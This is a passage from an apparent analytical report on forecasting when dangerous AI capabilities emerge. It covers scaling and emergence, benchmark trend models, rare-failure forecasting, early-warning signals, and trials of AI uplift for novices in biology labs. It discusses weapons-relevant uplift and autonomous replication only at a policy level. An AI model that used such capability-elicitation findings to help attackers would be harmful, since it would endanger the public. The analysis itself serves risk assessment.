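Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a reference class, because they assume that AI will follow the same patterns as past technologies unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique that partly agrees with their policies, objects that a technology is not normal just because its effects are gradual at first. The assumption may be reasonable, but it needs as much defence as a forecaster's choice of past cases.

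### Events nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is harder to assess than situations of Knight's uncertainty, in which people can at least list the possible events, because analysts can't include a future that nobody has thought of, or give it a probability. Regulators assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. For advanced AI, the list of possible harms is incomplete. People also tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst event they remember, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

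Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise described a car bomb spreading radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the wind direction. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, calls on the government to run the same kind of exercise for the most severe AI risks.

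*Dark Speculation* sorts harmful events into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but nobody has observed, and those that have occurred. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, begins by writing a detailed scenario, such as an AI-assisted failure of a power grid. The scenario sets out who acts, in what order, and what other decision would have prevented the disaster. Writing it moves the event from the first group to the second.

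The agency then sends the scenario to a separate community of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance. They estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. They also follow real events and revise their estimates for those. The agency combines the figures for imagined and observed events, publishes the result with the scenario, and starts on another scenario. If a power failure like the one described later happens, the event moves into the observed group, and the underwriters can compare their estimate with the actual loss.

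Suppose the underwriters estimate that the power failure would happen once every 500 years on average and cost $50 billion. The expected loss is then $100 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who writes no scenarios but has a probability π of thinking of the event anyway. On average, that analyst leaves out a share 1 − π of the expected loss, or $70 million a year if π is 30%. The gap is largest in the early rounds if analysts who write no scenarios gradually learn about the dangers in other ways.

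The procedure reintroduces numerical estimates, including the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimated losses, which they could work out from their policies and the buildings in the affected area. Underwriters who must also estimate how often an AI disaster will occur have no such records, so their probabilities are still judgements. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of imagined events have no "reality check", and that the errors add up over many rounds. They also warn that analysts who have written many scenarios may become too confident that they have missed little.

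A scenario's likelihood also depends on how specific it is. The chance that a bomb goes off at one named corner in Atlanta is almost zero, but the chance of a similar attack in some city is much higher, so underwriters need to know which of the two they are pricing. Added detail can also make a scenario more convincing while making it less probable, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that stories about future AI often contain more detail than the evidence supports. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to work independently, so someone who did not write the frightening story would judge how likely it is.

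### A pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues at Harvard, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, outlines two scenarios, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur.

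Casper told Pazzanese that the aim was to help prevent the attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion afterwards so that it doesn't happen again. The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds.

Someone can predict how an attack would happen without predicting that one will. Such a prediction can be right even if an attack is very unlikely, and although nobody can check it until one takes place, it can still guide precautions. In the interview, Casper said that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a closed model with poor safeguards. If he is right, regulators should look hardest at those two kinds of model, however likely they think such an attack is.

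Predictions like Casper's need careful wording. Casper's expectation would be wrong if attackers used a closed model with good safeguards. But after a successful attack, almost any safeguard that failed to stop it will look poor, so the prediction can be tested fairly only if someone has defined "poor" beforehand.

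## Why the emergence of a capability resists extrapolation

Multiplying probabilities and planning for a threshold both require some idea of when the capability will emerge. The obvious method is to extend a trend, which developers do very successfully for one measure of a language model's progress but much less successfully for particular capabilities.

### Smooth loss, abrupt abilities

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts, and it falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. As developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), text and computation, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such curves have held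 while the scale grew by a factor of more than ten million. A developer can therefore predict the loss of a large model by training a few much smaller ones.

A larger model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On three-digit addition and subtraction, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

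Experts can easily misread a model's failure, as results on the Word in Context test show. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much training computation.

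Many people took such results as evidence that nobody can forecast capabilities, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that the jumps came from harsh scoring. If a five-digit answer earns a mark only when all five digits are right, a model that improves steadily on each digit will have a score near zero for a long time, and then the score will rise quickly.

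"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability could come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3's arithmetic as one case. When wrong digits were counted instead of whole answers being marked right or wrong, the same outputs showed steady improvement as models grew. With more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

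### What later work found

Harsh scoring explains some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) compared more than 30 models trained on the same mixture of text by their loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model scored close to chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. The jump on the exam questions also appeared in the probability that each model gave to the right answer, a measure that can change gradually. Extrapolating from only the models with a loss above 2.2 would have predicted no improvement on these four sets.

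Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to extrapolate because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, it chooses the wrong answer even though it has become better at predicting the right one.

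The researchers measured how much this matters on a set of science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the model's raw score for the right answer was strongly correlated with training computation. Once they took the wrong options into account, this was true of only about 40%. A more lenient scoring rule did not restore the correlation.

Smooth improvement may not be the usual case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably on only 18 (39%) as the loss fell. On others, performance got worse, improved and then declined, showed no trend, or jumped. Small changes to the experiment could also change the pattern. On a test of common sense, the scores of one research group's models improved smoothly while those of another's rose and fell, although both groups had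 trained on the same text. Their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

Better experiments may remove some of this irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that even models with 4 million parameters follow smooth loss curves if researchers choose the best of hundreds of training settings. But they found that small errors compound when researchers extend the curves to much larger models, and they accept that careful scoring reduces but doesn't eliminate the irregularity on particular tasks.

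*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about the dispute. Researchers have now seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during training. The survey adds that a sharp change in behaviour can come from parts that each change gradually. In one set of controlled experiments, many small components slowly learned to do the same job, and their combined effect produced a sudden improvement.

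### A task with fifty steps

The dispute over scoring matters less to a risk assessor, because many hazards are all-or-nothing. A model that copies its files to another computer but cannot start running there has not replicated. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that, in policy generally, the measure people care about may really jump.

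Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰. It succeeds 0.5% of the time at 90% reliability per step, and 61% of the time at 99%. The table shows what happens if each new generation of models makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

| Generation | Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
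|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 73% |

Progress on the steps is perfectly regular, but a tester who looks only at the whole task won't see that regularity. If the tester gives each model 100 attempts, the first generation will almost certainly fail them all, and the second has a 60% chance of doing so. The third succeeds about 8 times and the fifth about 53 times. After two generations the tester may have seen only failures, even though the model is only three generations from succeeding more often than not.

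A tester who measured the individual steps could predict this, but the forecast would be very sensitive to small differences in reliability. If the next model's reliability per step could be anywhere from 97% to 99%, its chance of completing the task is between 22% and 61%. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which they rarely are, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge about their own version of the formula. If a model with 90% reliability per step learns to notice and repair half of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 95% and it becomes about fifteen times as likely to finish.

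In the running example, the capability had the same 25% chance of arriving every year. If success depends on many steps, however, the yearly chance is more likely to be negligible for some time and then high.

### Changes that do not come from larger training runs

Even a perfect curve relating training scale to ability would leave out other causes of improvement. Wei and colleagues stressed that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better training text can lower it. In one of their examples, training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. But another group soon obtained the same ability in smaller models with a different design.

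New methods can also give models abilities that increasing their scale had not. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest recent example. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them separately from ordinary language models. It links their abilities to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and to searching for an answer when the model is in use.

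Extra computation at the time of use can raise the chance of success without any change to the model. The second-generation model in the table completes the 50-step task 0.5% of the time. If a user can run it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, provided that the attempts are independent, failures have minor consequences and the user can recognise a success. Those conditions hold for some computer tasks, where the user can check whether a program runs, but they are much less likely to hold for laboratory work.

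Better tools have a similar effect because they take over steps the model does badly. If software performs 25 of the 50 steps without error, the same model's chance of success on a single attempt rises from 0.5% to about 7%.

Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training after the first stage often draws out abilities a model already had, so models built with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently. The study therefore estimates the best performance that a given amount of computation can support, rather than the average. This estimate is more useful for rating a hazard because the hazard comes from the most capable model.

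All of these changes can happen after the main training run has ended, so a capability can emerge in a model that has already been tested and released. A forecast of the next training run would not predict when this happens.

### What a trend line assumes

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by plotting ability against time instead of training scale, since improvements of every kind then contribute to the trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale for this purpose at Epoch AI, a research group, together with researchers from Google DeepMind. Single benchmarks are poor material for long trends because models go from failing them to nearly perfect scores within a few years. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gave each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

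score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. The slope depends on how much the questions in a benchmark vary in difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Even when ability rises in a straight line, scores on any one test rise abruptly. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3.3 and a slope of 4, a model at GPT-5's level would score 7%, one a year further along the trend would score 40%, and one a year after that would score 86%.

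The forecast assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. As a hard test, Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out, and it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. An algorithm that searched the whole record for a change in pace placed one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A model at GPT-5's level would be about 22 months away from scoring 50% on the invented benchmark at the slower rate, and 11 months away at the faster one.

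The acceleration is not certain. In simulations where progress was steady, the same procedure wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. But growth in METR's separate measure, the length of tasks models can complete, sped up by a similar factor in 2024.

The line also relies on a single number to describe what a model can do. This worked fairly well for most of the benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. A hazard that depends on an unusual mix of skills could therefore arrive well before or after the projected date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that when other methods of this kind were used to extract a general ability from benchmark scores, the result was largely a proxy for model size.

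The most important assumption in forecasting when models will pass a test is the test's difficulty, and the only evidence for that is how models have scored on it. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because almost every model was still scoring near the bottom. If no model has shown a capability at all, the scores give only a lower limit on its difficulty. At an improvement rate of 0.55 units a year, a capability with a difficulty of 4 is almost two years further away than one with a difficulty of 3, and the data may not distinguish between them.

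### Bringing an ability forward

Some researchers have tried to forecast emergence directly. Snell and colleagues began with models that could do no better than guess on a test and fine-tuned them on examples of the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They described the pattern with a formula:

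E(*n*) = *k*(log *n*)^*a* + *b*

Here E is the training loss at which the ability first appears after fine-tuning on *n* examples, and *k*, *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the experiments. The researchers predicted when the ability would appear without fine-tuning by reducing *n* to the few examples a user might put in an ordinary prompt.

They tried this on four standard tests that larger models were already known to pass, using only smaller models that failed them. In the best cases, they correctly predicted emergence in models trained with four times as much computation as the smaller ones. If developers quadrupled their computation every year, this would give them a year's warning.

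The method needs a named task and, in practice, hundreds of examples with correct answers. These are easy to find for arithmetic. For a weapons hazard, the developer would have to collect examples of the dangerous task and train a model on them, which would create a small-scale version of the capability it was trying to predict. The developer would also have no examples of a task that no person has yet managed to do.

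### Estimating rare behaviour from a sample

Wide use of a model can also expose failures that testing missed. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of missing it, but if a million users each make the request once, at least one will almost certainly get the harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives a method for predicting such failures.

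The researchers estimated the probability that each request in a test would produce the unwanted behaviour, including requests that had so far produced only refusals. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. They found that these probabilities grow regularly as the number of requests increases, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. In one comparison, they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

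This method is useful for a developer about to release a model to the public, but it is narrower in scope than predicting emergence. It requires an existing model, a behaviour that the testers specify in advance, and test requests that resemble those users will make. The last condition would fail if a determined attacker kept changing tactics. The method can show that a rare failure will become common with heavy use, but not what the next model will be able to do.

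### A warning signal inside small models

The most direct approach is to look inside a model during training for signs that an ability is forming. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability will predict B the next time A appears. Induction depends on a simpler component that tracks the previous token, and researchers already knew that this component forms first.

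Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings and different random starting points. In each run, he recorded when the component passed a fixed strength and when induction appeared. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the runs reached both points in the same order. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, and the change was already under way by then.

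A warning signal is useful only if it rarely appears when the capability is not about to emerge, so Howe also trained models that could not develop induction. He trained some on text with no repetition and gave others a design too simple for the ability. The signal gave no false alarms. He then fixed the forecasting rule in advance and applied it to new runs with different settings. The rule predicted the right interval in 10 out of 10 runs in one test and 9 out of 10 in another.

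The signal failed when Howe built a harder artificial language, in which tracking the previous token was useful even without induction. The component now formed whether or not induction could follow, and it gave false alarms in all 10 runs where he had blocked induction. He solved this by requiring a second signal at the same time, an early improvement in the model's behaviour on repeated text. Together, the two signals gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and correctly ranked all 10 runs in which induction appeared.

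When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the gap between the warning and the ability's emergence more than doubled, so a rule based on a fixed number of steps would have failed. He found afterwards that the warning tended to come about 84% of the way to emergence, and a rule based on that proportion passed a further test on five new runs.

These results are stronger than most evidence of this kind. Barez and colleagues point out that in nearly all studies of early warnings, researchers find a component in the finished model and then trace it through saved copies from earlier in training. Howe made predictions before seeing the results. But he studied one simple ability in models small enough to train on a single graphics card, and he acknowledges that the most capable systems differ in two ways. Most worrying capabilities have no known precursor,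 and a leading developer trains its largest model only once, with no blocked versions to show how often a warning would be false.

### Hazards whose parts nobody has listed

Each of these methods starts with something a person has already named. Epoch's scale needs a benchmark, Snell and colleagues' method needs a task with examples, Jones and colleagues' method needs a specified behaviour, and Howe's method needs a known precursor. Someone must therefore work out what the hazard consists of before anyone can forecast it.

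An incomplete list of steps can make the estimated likelihood too high or too low. Suppose assessors list 50 steps for a hazard and find that models are 99% reliable on each, which implies a 61% chance of success. If they have overlooked one further step that models complete only 1% of the time, the true chance is 0.6%. Or suppose that models are 90% reliable on each of the 50 steps, which implies a 0.5% chance of success. If a shorter route requires only 10 steps of the same difficulty, the true chance is at least 35%. Measuring the listed steps more accurately would not reveal either mistake.

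Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers had not deliberately trained models for many of the abilities that emerged, and that people probably did not know all the tasks existing models could perform. An ability can therefore appear before anyone has thought to test for it.

Some capabilities are harder to extrapolate than others. Autonomous replication by definition requires certain steps, such as gaining access to another computer. Developers can test these steps separately and track how reliably models complete each one, although they may still miss an unexpected route. Help with known weapons is harder to extrapolate, because much of the work takes place outside a computer and benchmarks only partly represent it. Help with novel weapons is the hardest, because nobody can list the steps in advance and measure how close models are to completing them.

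## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

Forecasters don't need to understand why trends break if their predictions are right often enough. Since 2025, several groups have published forecasts of AI capabilities specific enough to check, and many of the forecast dates have passed. The forecasts were mostly too low for test scores and much too high for how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

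### Test scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the benchmark scores of leading models. They took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and found that the best models' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line. They extended the line to future dates, then used an S-shaped curve to convert each rating into a benchmark score. This method came second of the six they tested on 38 existing models, and they chose it because the data it needs are public.

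Their forecasts for January 2026 covered three benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, Cybench contains problems from professional security competitions, and RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that human experts get 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores on these benchmarks at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people who answered an online survey about them.

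| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, simple tools | Pimpale and colleagues, best public tools | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Compared with the scores models achieved using the best tools, the forecast was 6 points too high on software and 16 points too low on security. The comparison for RE-Bench is rougher, because the forecast assumed little elicitation and the final score covers only five of the seven problems. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models did so by the end of 2025. This is within the interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

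The gap between the forecasts with and without good elicitation matters as much as the forecasts' errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% in March 2026 with good elicitation and in January 2028 without it. A forecast that doesn't specify the level of elicitation can therefore be off by almost two years even if it is right about AI progress.

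Some forecasters expected too much. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* records that the group had predicted 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. But over a longer period most of the errors ran the other way. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and Todd himself. Some of the comparisons were:

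- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. Models reached 94% by September.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd had forecast 23% by the end of 2026. Models reached 53% a year before that date.
- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models could complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, on METR's measure. Models got there in April.
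- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd explains his own early errors by saying that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also failed to appreciate that, on a new benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

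These results are not fully independent. If models in general improve faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and task length will all be too low, so the four results are closer to one surprise than to four. Over a different 18 months, the forecasts might have been too high. Accuracy also depends on who is forecasting. The 421 people in the online survey, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the best model scored 40.7%.

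Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. People can badly underestimate how well models will score on tests and still correctly predict how much effect the models will have in the real world.

### A virology test passed years early

For weapons hazards, the most relevant forecasts come from two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can work out why a virology experiment has gone wrong.

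The median respondent thought AI models would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared models with the virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, first without any assumption about AI and then on the assumption that models had gained certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

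| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures by AI companies against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and a law requiring makers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these safeguards together would remove most of the added risk.

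The two-term formula can be used to check whether such figures are consistent. If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk after success on the test is 1.5%, the chance of success can't exceed 20%. Any higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.3% even if there were no risk without success. If the risk without success is 0.2%, the chance of success is about 8%. Group medians don't have to satisfy the formula exactly, but these are consistent with the late dates respondents gave.

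The experts therefore seem to have set the baseline at 0.3% partly because they thought models would probably not pass the test soon. Once o3 had passed it, an assessor who trusted their conditional forecasts should have replaced 0.3% with 1.5%. A risk matrix might not have shown the change. If each annual risk stayed constant for five years, the totals would be about 1.5% and 7.3%, both in the 1 to 10% band.

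The experts associated more risk with a test score than with half of non-experts being able to make a virus, which is odd because the second condition is much closer to the harm. The order may be due to chance, because the medians are close and the panel is small. But the experts may also have assumed that a model able to beat virologists on a test could also do much else, or that its help would be as useful in a laboratory as on paper.

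### Beginners in a laboratory

The second survey concerned an experiment that could test the last of those assumptions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had very little laboratory experience. The researchers gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and the other 77 the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

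Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the result before they knew it.

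| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no increase. The trial's designers had been even more optimistic. They calculated the sample size by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

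The virologists were furthest from the truth, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was at first, though with only 17 virologists this is a guess. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, but the superforecasters were closest in most of Parry and colleagues' resampling checks. Superforecasters did best here but, by Todd's account, worst on AI progress. A habit of expecting modest change would produce both results, so a good record on one kind of question is weak evidence of skill on the other.

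### How much the trial settles

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five without. The median forecast of 27% success with AI was therefore too high for these beginners using these models. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been less than one in a million.

The trial's result does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They also combined the data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and some harm, but makes a tripling unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing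 how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

AI also seems to have helped participants somewhat with intermediate progress. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. At the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI. An attacker with more than eight weeks might eventually turn such progress into success.

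Other features of the trial make it hard to say whether real uplift would be larger or smaller. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, help a real attacker would not have. But the participants were not especially good at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

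The models are also old by now. Participants began with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the final weeks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on a planning step that required no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached that step, only 29 ended up with a workable plan, whereas the original analysis implied that 56 had chosen correctly. Of those 29, 12 (41%) then succeeded at the task.

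Bad advice now seems to have been a large part of the problem in the trial. Before this reanalysis, the results could be read as evidence that the main barrier was a lack of practical skill, which better models would do little to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several important mistakes, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift. The 41% is probably an overestimate, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, but it still makes the trial a poor guide to current models.

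It also casts doubt on the forecasters' revised predictions. After learning the result, they predicted that the success rate with AI would be 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 had been much too high, and they may have overcorrected.

### How little the risk forecasts moved

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer before the trial's result was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The median doesn't show this disagreement, which is far wider than most likelihood categories can represent.

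Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. The median fell to 0.2%. Thirty people left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of answers also narrowed, but people who have seen each other's forecasts may converge without becoming more accurate.

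A small change was reasonable because the trial tested models from 2025, while the question was about 2028. The risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, and the trial provides no evidence about that. Respondents still regarded the trial as relevant. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised their median estimate of the risk to 0.7%. If half of the beginners succeeded, they put it at 1.3%.

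That last figure is close to the 1.25% from the first survey, where the experts had imagined AI enabling half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The two panels thus gave similar answers when the condition concerned what people could do, but their estimates were less consistent when it was based on a test score. The first panel had associated AI matching virologists on the test with a risk of 1.5%. By the second survey, o3 had already matched them, yet the second panel's starting estimate was 0.3%.

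The comparison is loose because the panels and the definitions of the outbreak differed. The second panel may also have given credit for safeguards that companies had since introduced. But a simpler explanation is that a test seems less alarming once a model has passed it and little has happened. If so, forecasts conditional on a test score are a poor basis for planning, since people may abandon them once a model reaches that score.

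### Early on the test, late in the laboratory

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched expert virologists on a test, years earlier than the median forecast. In a trial that summer, a group of beginners with access to o3 and several other leading models did no better on the core tasks than a group without them. Whether the capability emerged early or late therefore depends on whether an assessor defines it by a model's test score or by how much access to the model improves people's performance.

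A developer's own classification gives another date for when a capability arrived. Respondents to the survey Epoch AI analysed gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that forecasters underestimated uplift, but one such event doesn't make 30% a bad forecast. The classification is also a company's judgement about its own model, and a developer may assign a higher level as a precaution, as Anthropic does with CB-1.

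An assessor who multiplies the chance that a capability emerges by the chance that it causes harm must define the capability the same way in both estimates. In the running example, the yearly chance of harm was 2% with the capability and 0.2% without it, and the 2% assumed that the capability was of real use to an attacker. Suppose a model has just passed a test, and the assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that it gives attackers real help. The chance of harm in the next year is then 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.2%, or 0.74%. An assessor who took the test result as proof of the capability would use 2% and overstate the risk by a factor of almost three. One who assumed no uplift until a trial showed it would use 0.2% and understate the risk by a factor of almost four.

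Test scores still have an advantage for triggering precautions, because developers can get them within days of training a model. Active Site's trial took eight weeks to run and about six more months to publish, and by then the companies had released newer models. An assessor could use the score to decide when to look more closely, and assign the higher likelihood category only with evidence that people can do more with the model's help.

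## What it shows when a test finds no dangerous capability

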